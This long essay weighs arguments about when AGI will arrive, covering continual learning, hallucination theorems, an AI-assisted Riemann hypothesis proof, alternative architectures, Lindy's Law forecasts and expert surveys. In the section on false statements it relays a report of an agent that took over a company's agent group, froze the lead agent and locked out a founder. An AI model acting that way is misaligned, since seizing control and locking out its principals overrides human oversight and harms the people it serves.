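Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that LLMs were a dead end. His criticism is unexpected because people often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* in favour of scaling. The essay argues that general methods which exploit more compute beat methods built on human knowledge. Language models learn to predict what a person would say, but in Sutton's view they never learn to predict what will happen when they act, so in normal use they can't learn from outcomes they didn't predict.

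Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, told Patel a month later that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models can't keep what they learn. He compared a model's context to a person's working memory. People seem to turn some of what is in working memory into lasting knowledge when they sleep, but a model with fixed weights has no equivalent process.

Patel's own version, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), is about work. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played either. Nobody would learn this way, however good the instructions became, and Patel thinks companies face the same problem when they try to improve an AI employee with a better prompt. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to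 finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

Developers have three partial substitutes. The first is to lengthen the context so that the agent can use more of its experience. But standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as much of that calculation. An agent that processes 100,000 tokens an hour would also fill a million-token context in ten hours.

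Notes need less computing power, and people can read and correct them. But an agent can note only what it recognises as important and can put into words, which is why the students in Patel's saxophone example fail to learn.

A company could change the weights by training each new version on records of past work, or keep a small set of extra weights for each customer. But training on new material tends to damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A single conversation also provides very few examples, so the inefficiency that worries Sutskever matters here too. And a company that changed its model every night would have to keep testing whether it was still safe.

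Amodei argued on Patel's podcast in February 2026 that broad training and long contexts might be enough without continual learning. Some later evidence supports him. OpenAI's context management raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points without changing the model's weights. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more impressive, because the work lasted from 6 October to 16 November, far longer than a single context could cover. Claude could build on each intermediate result that the checking software accepted, which served as an exact, permanent note.

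A mathematical library is close to an ideal notebook, though, because a theorem means the same thing to whoever reads it later. An employee's knowledge of which client needs careful handling is much harder to record, and no software can check it. Continual learning is still the critics' best example of a missing ability, at least for jobs that depend on this sort of knowledge.

### False statements

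Gary Marcus has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks have trouble separating facts about individuals, because they spread all their knowledge across the same weights instead of storing separate records. He predicted that larger models would still invent facts. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was a poor forecast of what models could do, but a much better forecast of their reliability. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at retrieving memories without making things up.

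Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematical account of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Any model that generates statements can also be used to classify them, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when classifying them, minus some correction terms.

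Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the only way to tell whether one is correct is to have seen it before. By a standard statistical result, the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the share never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score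 only when the answer has a more than 90% chance of being right.

OpenAI illustrated this with a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model scores higher under the usual method, which counts only correct answers, but almost anyone would rather work with the newer one.

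These theorems don't prove that every language model must state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid them entirely by answering only from a database and a calculator and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound applies to a pretrained model that imitates its training text, not to one that has learned to abstain or that looks birthdays up. The birthday result also has little bearing on errors of reasoning.

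*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a broader theorem. For any list of computable language models, it is possible to construct a set of correct answers such that every model on the list gets at least one wrong. The same construction works against any computer program, so the theorem doesn't show whether LLM-style systems are less reliable than a new architecture would be.

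Marcus has better support from everyday use. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, relays an account from late November of an agent running on Astra 6.2 that took over a company's internal group of agents, froze the lead agent and locked out one of the founders. The trouble began when the founder's question about an old security flaw set off the lead agent's content filters. One anecdote can't establish a failure rate, but few employers would accept even a small chance of this. Companies can manage unreliable agents by checking their work, as they already do with people, but the cost of checking will limit how much work they hand over.

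### New ideas

Critics also said language models could only recombine what people had already written. Patel had asked for years why systems that had memorised so much of science hadn't used it to make a discovery. Mathematics offered a clear test because many experts believed some of its famous open problems would need new ideas. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields.

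In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years and concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

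In September, OpenAI said its agents had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In this version, an outside force acts on the fluid. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results the same day. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that OpenAI had put its results fully into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, while Buckmaster held one result back because the Lean check wasn't finished.

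OpenAI then released 706 significant results on 6 October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. They included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had been able to understand this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, and that one of them called the implications "staggering".

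### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For large enough *s*, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. These points control how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

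In August Claude raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the right line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved that all of them lie on it, and had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper.

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which checks that each step follows from basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. A day after the announcement, the two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths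 groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. They also ran the checks on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

Software can't verify that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to confirm it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, writes that the checks covered this, and that the code doesn't change the definition or exploit a loophole. The proof is therefore very unlikely to be wrong. Formal recognition will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication and a two-year wait before it considers an award.

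Hardly anyone yet understands the argument. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions on 25 November, one of about 300,000 lines for readability and one of 76,000. Independent checks of the compact version succeeded as well, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). But ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that no mathematician had read it all the way through. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page guide to the ideas, with help from three AI systems, and it still has gaps. (Many reports say that a written version of the original runs to more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science reports that Alpöge later said he had been joking about the length.)

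### How much of the work was human

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with transformations applied one after another, and that Claude determined how many the argument needed. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial later steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in them. He warned that his summary of those steps "might make zero sense".

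The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. That fits Alpöge's account of how the work was divided. Anyone with a suitable computer can check the proof, but nearly all the evidence for the division of labour comes from Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Claude did a larger share of the work when the proof was later shortened. According to ITHome, it wrote all the code and documentation for the shorter version, with people giving direction and advice, and some parts needed completely new arguments.

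Nobody knows whether Claude could have done it without Alpöge, or with an average mathematician in his place. People may also have been closer to a solution than they thought. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete 900-page proof on the same day, after almost 12 years of work without AI. Brian Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, considers Masullo's proof credible and free of major gaps. Conrad called it "completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand.

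### What the proof implies for AGI

Forecasters had underestimated AI in mathematics. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and Understanding AI reports that a group of superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of Clay's prize problems by the end of the year. The proof also counts against LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. If each of its 17 million lines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, the whole proof would be right about once in 24 million attempts. Errors did not accumulate this way because Lean rejected wrong steps before Claude could build on them.

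It is still unclear whether the proof contains new ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things that people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he thought the November proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to say whether it was a conceptual breakthrough or a very skilful use of existing techniques. Early readers report that it draws on an enormous range of modern number theory, which suggests new connections more than a new type of mathematics, though Tao had counted either as enough.

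In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that people can share and understand, and by that standard Claude hasn't produced one. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, and most mathematicians care more about understanding than about the bare answer. But it is a weaker argument about what AI can do, because a system that reliably reached correct results nobody could follow would still be extremely capable, and dangerous for the same reason.

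The better objection is that mathematics suits these systems unusually well. All the material is symbolic, practice is unlimited, and Lean can check conclusively whether each step is correct. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Some evidence for this appeared in the same month. METR's staff had models design evaluations for them and found none useful. The writer Kelsey Piper, quoted in thezvi, still found it very hard to get models to write good prose, though others disagreed with her about the newest model.

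The Riemann proof therefore refutes the strongest form of one criticism, because it shows that an LLM-style system can contribute to results that no human had reached. It brings Amodei's "powerful AI" noticeably closer. It matters much less for minimal AGI, because a system could fall short of that standard by failing at something most people do every day.

### A claimed proof that AGI is intractable

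In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a claim that, if correct, would settle the matter for every kind of machine learning. They imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions, with as many error-free examples of human behaviour as needed. The engineer's method must produce a program of limited size that behaves as a person might in new situations, and the program only has to do this slightly better than chance.

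"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" proves that a method that could always learn human-like behavior from data in a reasonable time would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve. If that belief is right, the time needed grows faster than any polynomial as situations get more complex, and soon becomes impractical for any developer. The paper concludes that machine learning can't produce human-like intelligence in practice, and calls existing systems "decoys".

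Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no efficient method can handle every possible pattern of behaviour, including those constructed to be as hard as possible, but human behaviour is one particular, highly regular pattern. Similarly, no known efficient method is guaranteed to find the shortest route through any set of cities, yet software often finds it for thousands of real ones.

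Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. They would also have to account for each learning system's built-in preference for some patterns over others, which can make a problem easy even if it is intractable in general. Until someone does both, the theorem is no obstacle to the scaling position. Even a repaired theorem couldn't support the new-architecture position, because it would rule out every design that learns from data, including LeCun's.

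## How long a new architecture would take

Critics who think language models lack some essential ability usually conclude that AGI needs a new architecture. Developing one could take two years or fifty, depending on how different the design must be, whether someone already has the idea, and how long it takes to build at full scale.

### Improvement or replacement

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the present approach from paradigm shifts, which would be more dramatic changes, such as a completely new network or training procedure. They report fairly broad agreement that the basic recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning and fixed weights won't reach AGI. But they class most of the additions now in development as evolutions, because a very large research community is already working on them with the biggest models.

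| Change | What it alters | Genewein and colleagues' class |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a large external memory | What the model can look up | Evolution |
| Longer reasoning, more tools | How much work goes into an answer | Evolution |
| Networks such as Mamba, which replace attention with something cheaper | The network itself | Evolution |
| Continual learning | The fixed weights | Evolution |
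| World models | Planning, and perhaps the whole training method | Either |
| RL from the start of training | Pretraining | Paradigm shift |
| Spiking neurons on new kinds of chip | Almost everything | Paradigm shift |

The word "architecture" is a poor guide to this boundary. Mamba is a different architecture from the transformer, but a company could train it on the same text to predict the same tokens. V-JEPA 2, which is based on LeCun's ideas, is a well-known alternative to language models, but it consists largely of transformers and differs mainly in what it learns to predict.

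A transformer with continual learning is the hardest case to classify. Supporters of scaling could call it an improved language model because the network, the pretraining and most of the software would stay the same, while supporters of a new architecture could call it a new way of learning because the weights would no longer stay fixed after training. If such a system reached AGI in 2030, both groups could claim to have been right, so people betting on the question would need to agree in advance how to count it.

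Readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten disagree about how big a change continual learning would be. One argued that a system trained to imitate people can't become a continual learner afterwards and has to learn that way from the start. Another thought the obstacle was mostly economic, because companies replace their models every few months and a customer's own copy would lose what it had learned at each upgrade.

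The time needed to develop a new architecture affects the date of AGI more than what the architecture is called. If developers can add continual learning to an existing model, the work might take months. A design that has to be trained from scratch needs its own large training run, and one that needs new chips can't be used until factories make them.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun's candidate is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun says he has worked on this problem for over 15 years and spent the first ten "essentially failing", because he was trying to predict individual pixels.

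JEPA predicts a summary instead. One network, the encoder, turns a piece of video into a list of numbers. Another, the predictor, uses that list to predict the list for a hidden or later piece. Training adjusts both networks to bring the prediction closer to the encoder's output for that piece. The encoder should learn to keep what helps prediction, such as the position of a cup, and drop what nobody could predict, such as the flicker of light on it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

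The main difficulty is collapse, in which the encoder produces the same numbers for every video. The predictor is then always right, but the system has learned nothing. Developers therefore need a training method that keeps the encoder's summaries informative.

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and a million images, then on about 62 hours of robot data to teach it how actions change a scene. To move a cup, the system predicts the results of many possible movements and picks the one that should bring the scene closest to the goal. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), it completed 65–80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, using robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data.

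That is a good result for 62 hours of robot data, but it was achieved in controlled laboratories and is a very small part of what any definition of AGI requires. In October 2026 LeCun and four colleagues proposed H-JEPA, which stacks several such models to plan further ahead. The top model predicts the most distant future, and its predictions become intermediate goals for the model below.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. By August it had published theoretical papers but no model that outsiders could test, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. FutureSearch gives a median forecast of May 2028 for the company's first public product or model, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. It assigns a 15% chance to an AMI world model beating the best language models on a recognised test before 2028. The forecaster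 admits to believing in LLMs, which may have lowered that figure. But AMI's own chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, describes world models as complementary to language models, a much weaker claim than LeCun's.

### Learning from experience, and changing weights in use

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton propose another candidate in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over years instead of short sessions. Rewards would come more from measurable results in the world, such as a student's exam marks, than from people's ratings.

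The best-known evidence comes from games. In 2017 Silver's team at DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. It played against itself and learned to beat the strongest existing programs at all three. Most jobs don't allow this kind of practice, because a company can't risk bankruptcy thousands of times to learn how to set prices. Developers already use reinforcement learning on language models, so the new part of the proposal is to rely much less on human text.

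Other researchers want networks that keep changing their weights while in use, which standard methods handle badly. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as low as that of a network without hidden layers. Regularly resetting a few little-used units kept the network able to learn.

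*Titans* (2024), by Google researchers, adds a memory module whose weights change while the model reads, especially when the text is surprising. Small models with this module could find facts in texts of over two million tokens, but this tests memory within one text rather than learning over months. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a language model to write notes on a passage and update its weights with them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with about 33% after training on the passage alone. It gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

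Ilya Sutskever hasn't disclosed his method. He told Patel that he wanted a system that learns as well as a person and keeps learning on the job, and he expected one in 5 to 20 years. FutureSearch reports that his company's valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion in under a year. The increase shows investors' confidence in Sutskever, but outsiders have no results by which to judge his approach.

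### Alexander's calculation

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander asked how long a replacement would take if language models can't become AGI. His argument relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) traces the rule's light-hearted origin to a journalist's commentary on television about 60 years ago.

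Suppose an approach has lasted *a* years, and the present is equally likely to fall at any point in its lifetime. There is then a 50% chance that the approach is still in the first half of its life, which means it will last at least another *a* years. More generally:

P(it lasts at least *t* more years) = a/(a + t)

The chance of a replacement within *t* years is therefore t/(a + t). This is 50% when *t* equals *a*, and 25% when *t* is a third of *a*. The transformer dates from 2017, so in 2026 the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the formula gives a 25% chance within just over five years and a 50% chance within 16.

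Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs such a breakthrough should give it about a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the need for a new paradigm as proof that AGI is remote, though the exact figures are much less certain.

### The choice of starting date

Alexander's list of landmark discoveries includes several other possible starting points. The table applies the same formula to them.

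| Approach to be replaced | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
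| Multilayer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

Alexander chose transformers and deep learning because critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with LLMs. This choice is fair to LeCun, whose alternative is still deep learning. But it is debatable when deep learning began, because its standard training method, backpropagation, became widely known in 1986. Counting from then makes deep learning 40 years old and moves the 25% point from five years to 13.

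*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises the same difficulty of defining what lasts, as well as the question of how often to update the prediction. Updating produces odd results soon after a discovery. For example, one year after the transformer paper, the formula would have given an even chance of an equally important successor within another year.

The formula is also hard to test on so few cases. In 1976, nine years after Alexander's date for multilayer networks, it would have given a median date of 1985 for the next landmark, which by his list came in 2010. The median would have been 25 years too early, but the formula would also have given a 21% chance that the landmark would come in 2010 or later, so the case doesn't refute it.

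### Whether one breakthrough is enough

Another weakness of Alexander's list is that he compiled it with hindsight from the steps that led to language models. The next major discovery could replace the transformer without producing AGI, just as the transformer replaced earlier networks without producing it.

LeCun told Manyika that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" were still necessary. If that means three, and each independently has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having all three by then is 1.6%. The median wait rises from nine years for one breakthrough to about 35 for all three. This is probably too pessimistic, since one discovery often makes another easier, but it shows how much Alexander's result depends on the assumption that only one breakthrough is needed.

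Alexander expects later breakthroughs to be harder to find, but he thinks the growing number of AI researchers will at least make up for this. He therefore treats Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait for a new architecture. But he also says the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If so, most of the new researchers are improving language models, and counting them all overstates the effort going into finding a replacement.

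He also argues that if scaling stalled, companies would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had, find one that worked, and continue. OpenAI's recent history partly fits this, because reasoning models kept progress going while the company's pretraining loss barely improved. But reasoning models extended the existing approach, so their success is weak evidence that companies have a workable replacement for it.

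### From an idea to a full-scale system

Developing a new paradigm into AGI would take time after its discovery. Alexander notes that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but says that most of that time was spent scaling up, which companies have now done, so a company willing to bet on a new idea could quickly give it enormous compute. The table adds different delays to his figures, assuming that the next breakthrough is enough for AGI.

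| Delay after discovery | Successor to transformers: 25% / 50% chance by | Successor to deep learning: 25% / 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2029 / 2035 | 2031 / 2042 |
| 2 years | 2031 / 2037 | 2033 / 2044 |
| 5 years | 2034 / 2040 | 2036 / 2047 |
| 10 years | 2039 / 2045 | 2041 / 2052 |

LeCun says that practically every mobile speech system used deep learning within 18 months of the first papers showing that it improved speech recognition. But he also says that a new idea can take 5 to 30 years to change an industry, as deep learning did. Both can be true if industry adopts a method quickly once it clearly works, and getting it to work is the slow part. Large data centres shorten the scaling stage, but they may not help much with a problem like the one LeCun spent ten years on in his work with pixels.

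People who think a new approach could reach AGI within seven years cite the progress of language models. OpenAI described its first GPT model in 2018. Seven years later, language models solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard, which would have sounded absurd in 2018. A new approach would also start with far more compute, better software and more engineers than GPT did.

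A sceptic would reply that those seven years of rapid progress didn't produce AGI. If language models do reach it between 2028 and 2031, that will be 10 to 13 years after the first GPT. A successor might take less time, but much of today's hardware and software is designed for transformers and would be less useful for a very different architecture. Seven years therefore seems possible, but it doesn't seem reasonable to treat it as the normal case.

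The wait for a new architecture may also have begun already. LeCun published the plan behind his present research in 2022, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. If that plan is right, the central idea already exists, and a ten-year delay counted from then would end in 2032.

### LeCun's own dates

LeCun expects a longer wait. While he was still at Meta, The Decoder quoted him as expecting AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years". In a 2024 interview, he said his research plan would take at least a decade and probably much longer. At Brown University in April 2026, he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. The university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the problem is "almost certainly much harder than we think",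 as it has been throughout the history of AI.

LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but these statements give only minimum waits. None gives a median, so a chart that places him at 2035 or 2040 is a guess. His best case is surprisingly close to Alexander's, since both allow for a promising new approach by about 2031. But LeCun treats this as the most he can hope for and expects a long wait afterwards.

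His definition also pushes the date back. After the announcement of the Riemann proof, he pointed out that AI still couldn't drive a car everywhere a person can or match an eight-year-old's physical skills. Other users replied that driverless taxis were already carrying passengers, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

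The proof is compatible with LeCun's view. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that he thinks language models excel at mathematics and coding because the sequences are predictable, unlike most of the real world. His dates are therefore weaker evidence about when AI could do most desk jobs.

### Whether present systems could find the new design

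LeCun could be right that language models will never become AGI, and Amodei could still be right that AGI is only a year or two away, if language models invented their own replacement. Alexander expects AI researchers to speed up the search for a successor to the transformer. In Cotra's model, a tenfold gain in labour makes research go 3.2 times as fast. If the search sped up by that much, Alexander's median wait would fall from nine years to just under three.

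LeCun expects AI to remain a research tool for a long time. He describes future systems as "diligent research assistants" that may be better than people at solving individual problems, while people still decide what to work on. He also thinks scientists given too much direction produce only expected results. By that reasoning, assistants that mainly follow instructions would speed up improvements to the present approach much more than they would help replace it.

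Automated search has already produced a new learning method. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Silver and colleagues let a program adjust the rule that simulated agents used to learn, keeping changes that made the agents perform better. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and also worked well on games not used in the search. People still chose the kind of network, the general form of the rule and the measure of success.

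Whether AI can go further depends largely on how easily it can test its ideas. No tool can certify that a new way of learning leads to AGI, as Lean can certify a mathematical proof. Small experiments give quick results that may not hold at full scale, and a method meant to build up knowledge over months may take months to evaluate. Someone also has to decide what to measure, and models have so far been poor at designing evaluations. AI therefore seems better prepared to search for a new architecture than to recognise one that could lead to AGI.

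## What surveys and forecasting platforms measure

Surveys and forecasting platforms collect opinions from many more people than LeCun, Hassabis and Sutskever. Their latest median dates for something like AGI range from 2028 to 2098. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions.

### Whether scaling will be enough

The presidential panel report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) included a survey of 475 people. Of these, 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The question was about whether scaling would lead to AGI, not when AGI would arrive, so the 76% could include both someone who expected a new way of learning to produce AGI in 2028 and someone who expected AGI in 2100.

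The question also covered current AI approaches in general, not just language models, and "scaling up" was open to interpretation. Someone who expected developers to add continual learning to a transformer could reasonably answer "unlikely", because that is more than scaling, but Genewein and colleagues class the same change as an evolution of the present approach. The 76% therefore probably includes some people whose expectations are close to the scaling position.

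About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so the survey predates all 2026 systems.

In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers separate questions about when AGI would arrive and what it would require. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. But 52% also said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years away. The sample is too small to show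 how common this view is among researchers, but it does show that doubting scaling doesn't imply expecting AGI late.

### Every task, or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys on AI timelines. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The best-known question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another is when every occupation could be fully automated. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

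| Survey | Every task | Years away | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The figures for 2016 and December 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

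The two dates from 2023 are 69 years apart, which is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every job. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts asked when occupations would become *automatable*, so an occupation would count even if nobody had yet adopted the machines that could do it.

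The wording around the questions probably explains part of the gap. Respondents asked about occupations considered several particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, before estimating when all jobs would be automatable. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the abstract phrase "every task" doesn't. Only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know how much each difference contributed. The gap had shrunk to 56 years by December 2024, but Portfolio reports that it was still unexplained.

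Even for a single definition, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some respondents to name the years in which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks others for the chance within fixed numbers of years. The second form tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate such framing effects at 10 to 15 years, as large as the whole shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is still informative because AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical.

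Analysts must make further choices to turn the answers into one date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that they first fit a continuous curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. Suppose a respondent gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 50. None of these answers reaches 50%, so the median depends on how the curve continues after year 50. If the yearly chance stays about the same after that, the median is roughly 120 years away, and if it doubles, about 85. The dates for full automation are especially sensitive to the choice of curve, because many of them lie far beyond anything the respondents considered.

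### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting other events). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is much stricter than Legg's minimal AGI, and it excludes a system that a company keeps for itself.

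The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The often-quoted median year of 2050 assumes that this happens. A forecaster who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%). That chance would reach 50% around 2058, judging by the experts' conditional estimate of 75% by 2065. The experts' conditional forecast also gave a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047.

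Panellists were predicting what other panellists would agree on, which isn't quite the same as predicting AGI. If the arguments over GPT-6 Astra are any guide, agreement could come some time after the capability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a more serious problem with another question from the same panel. The institute asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid, and treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 30% of the panel to call it rapid, should have answered 30%. The institute corrected its wording but said its main findings still stood. Its AGI question asks for a probability, so it doesn't have this problem.

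### The two Metaculus questions

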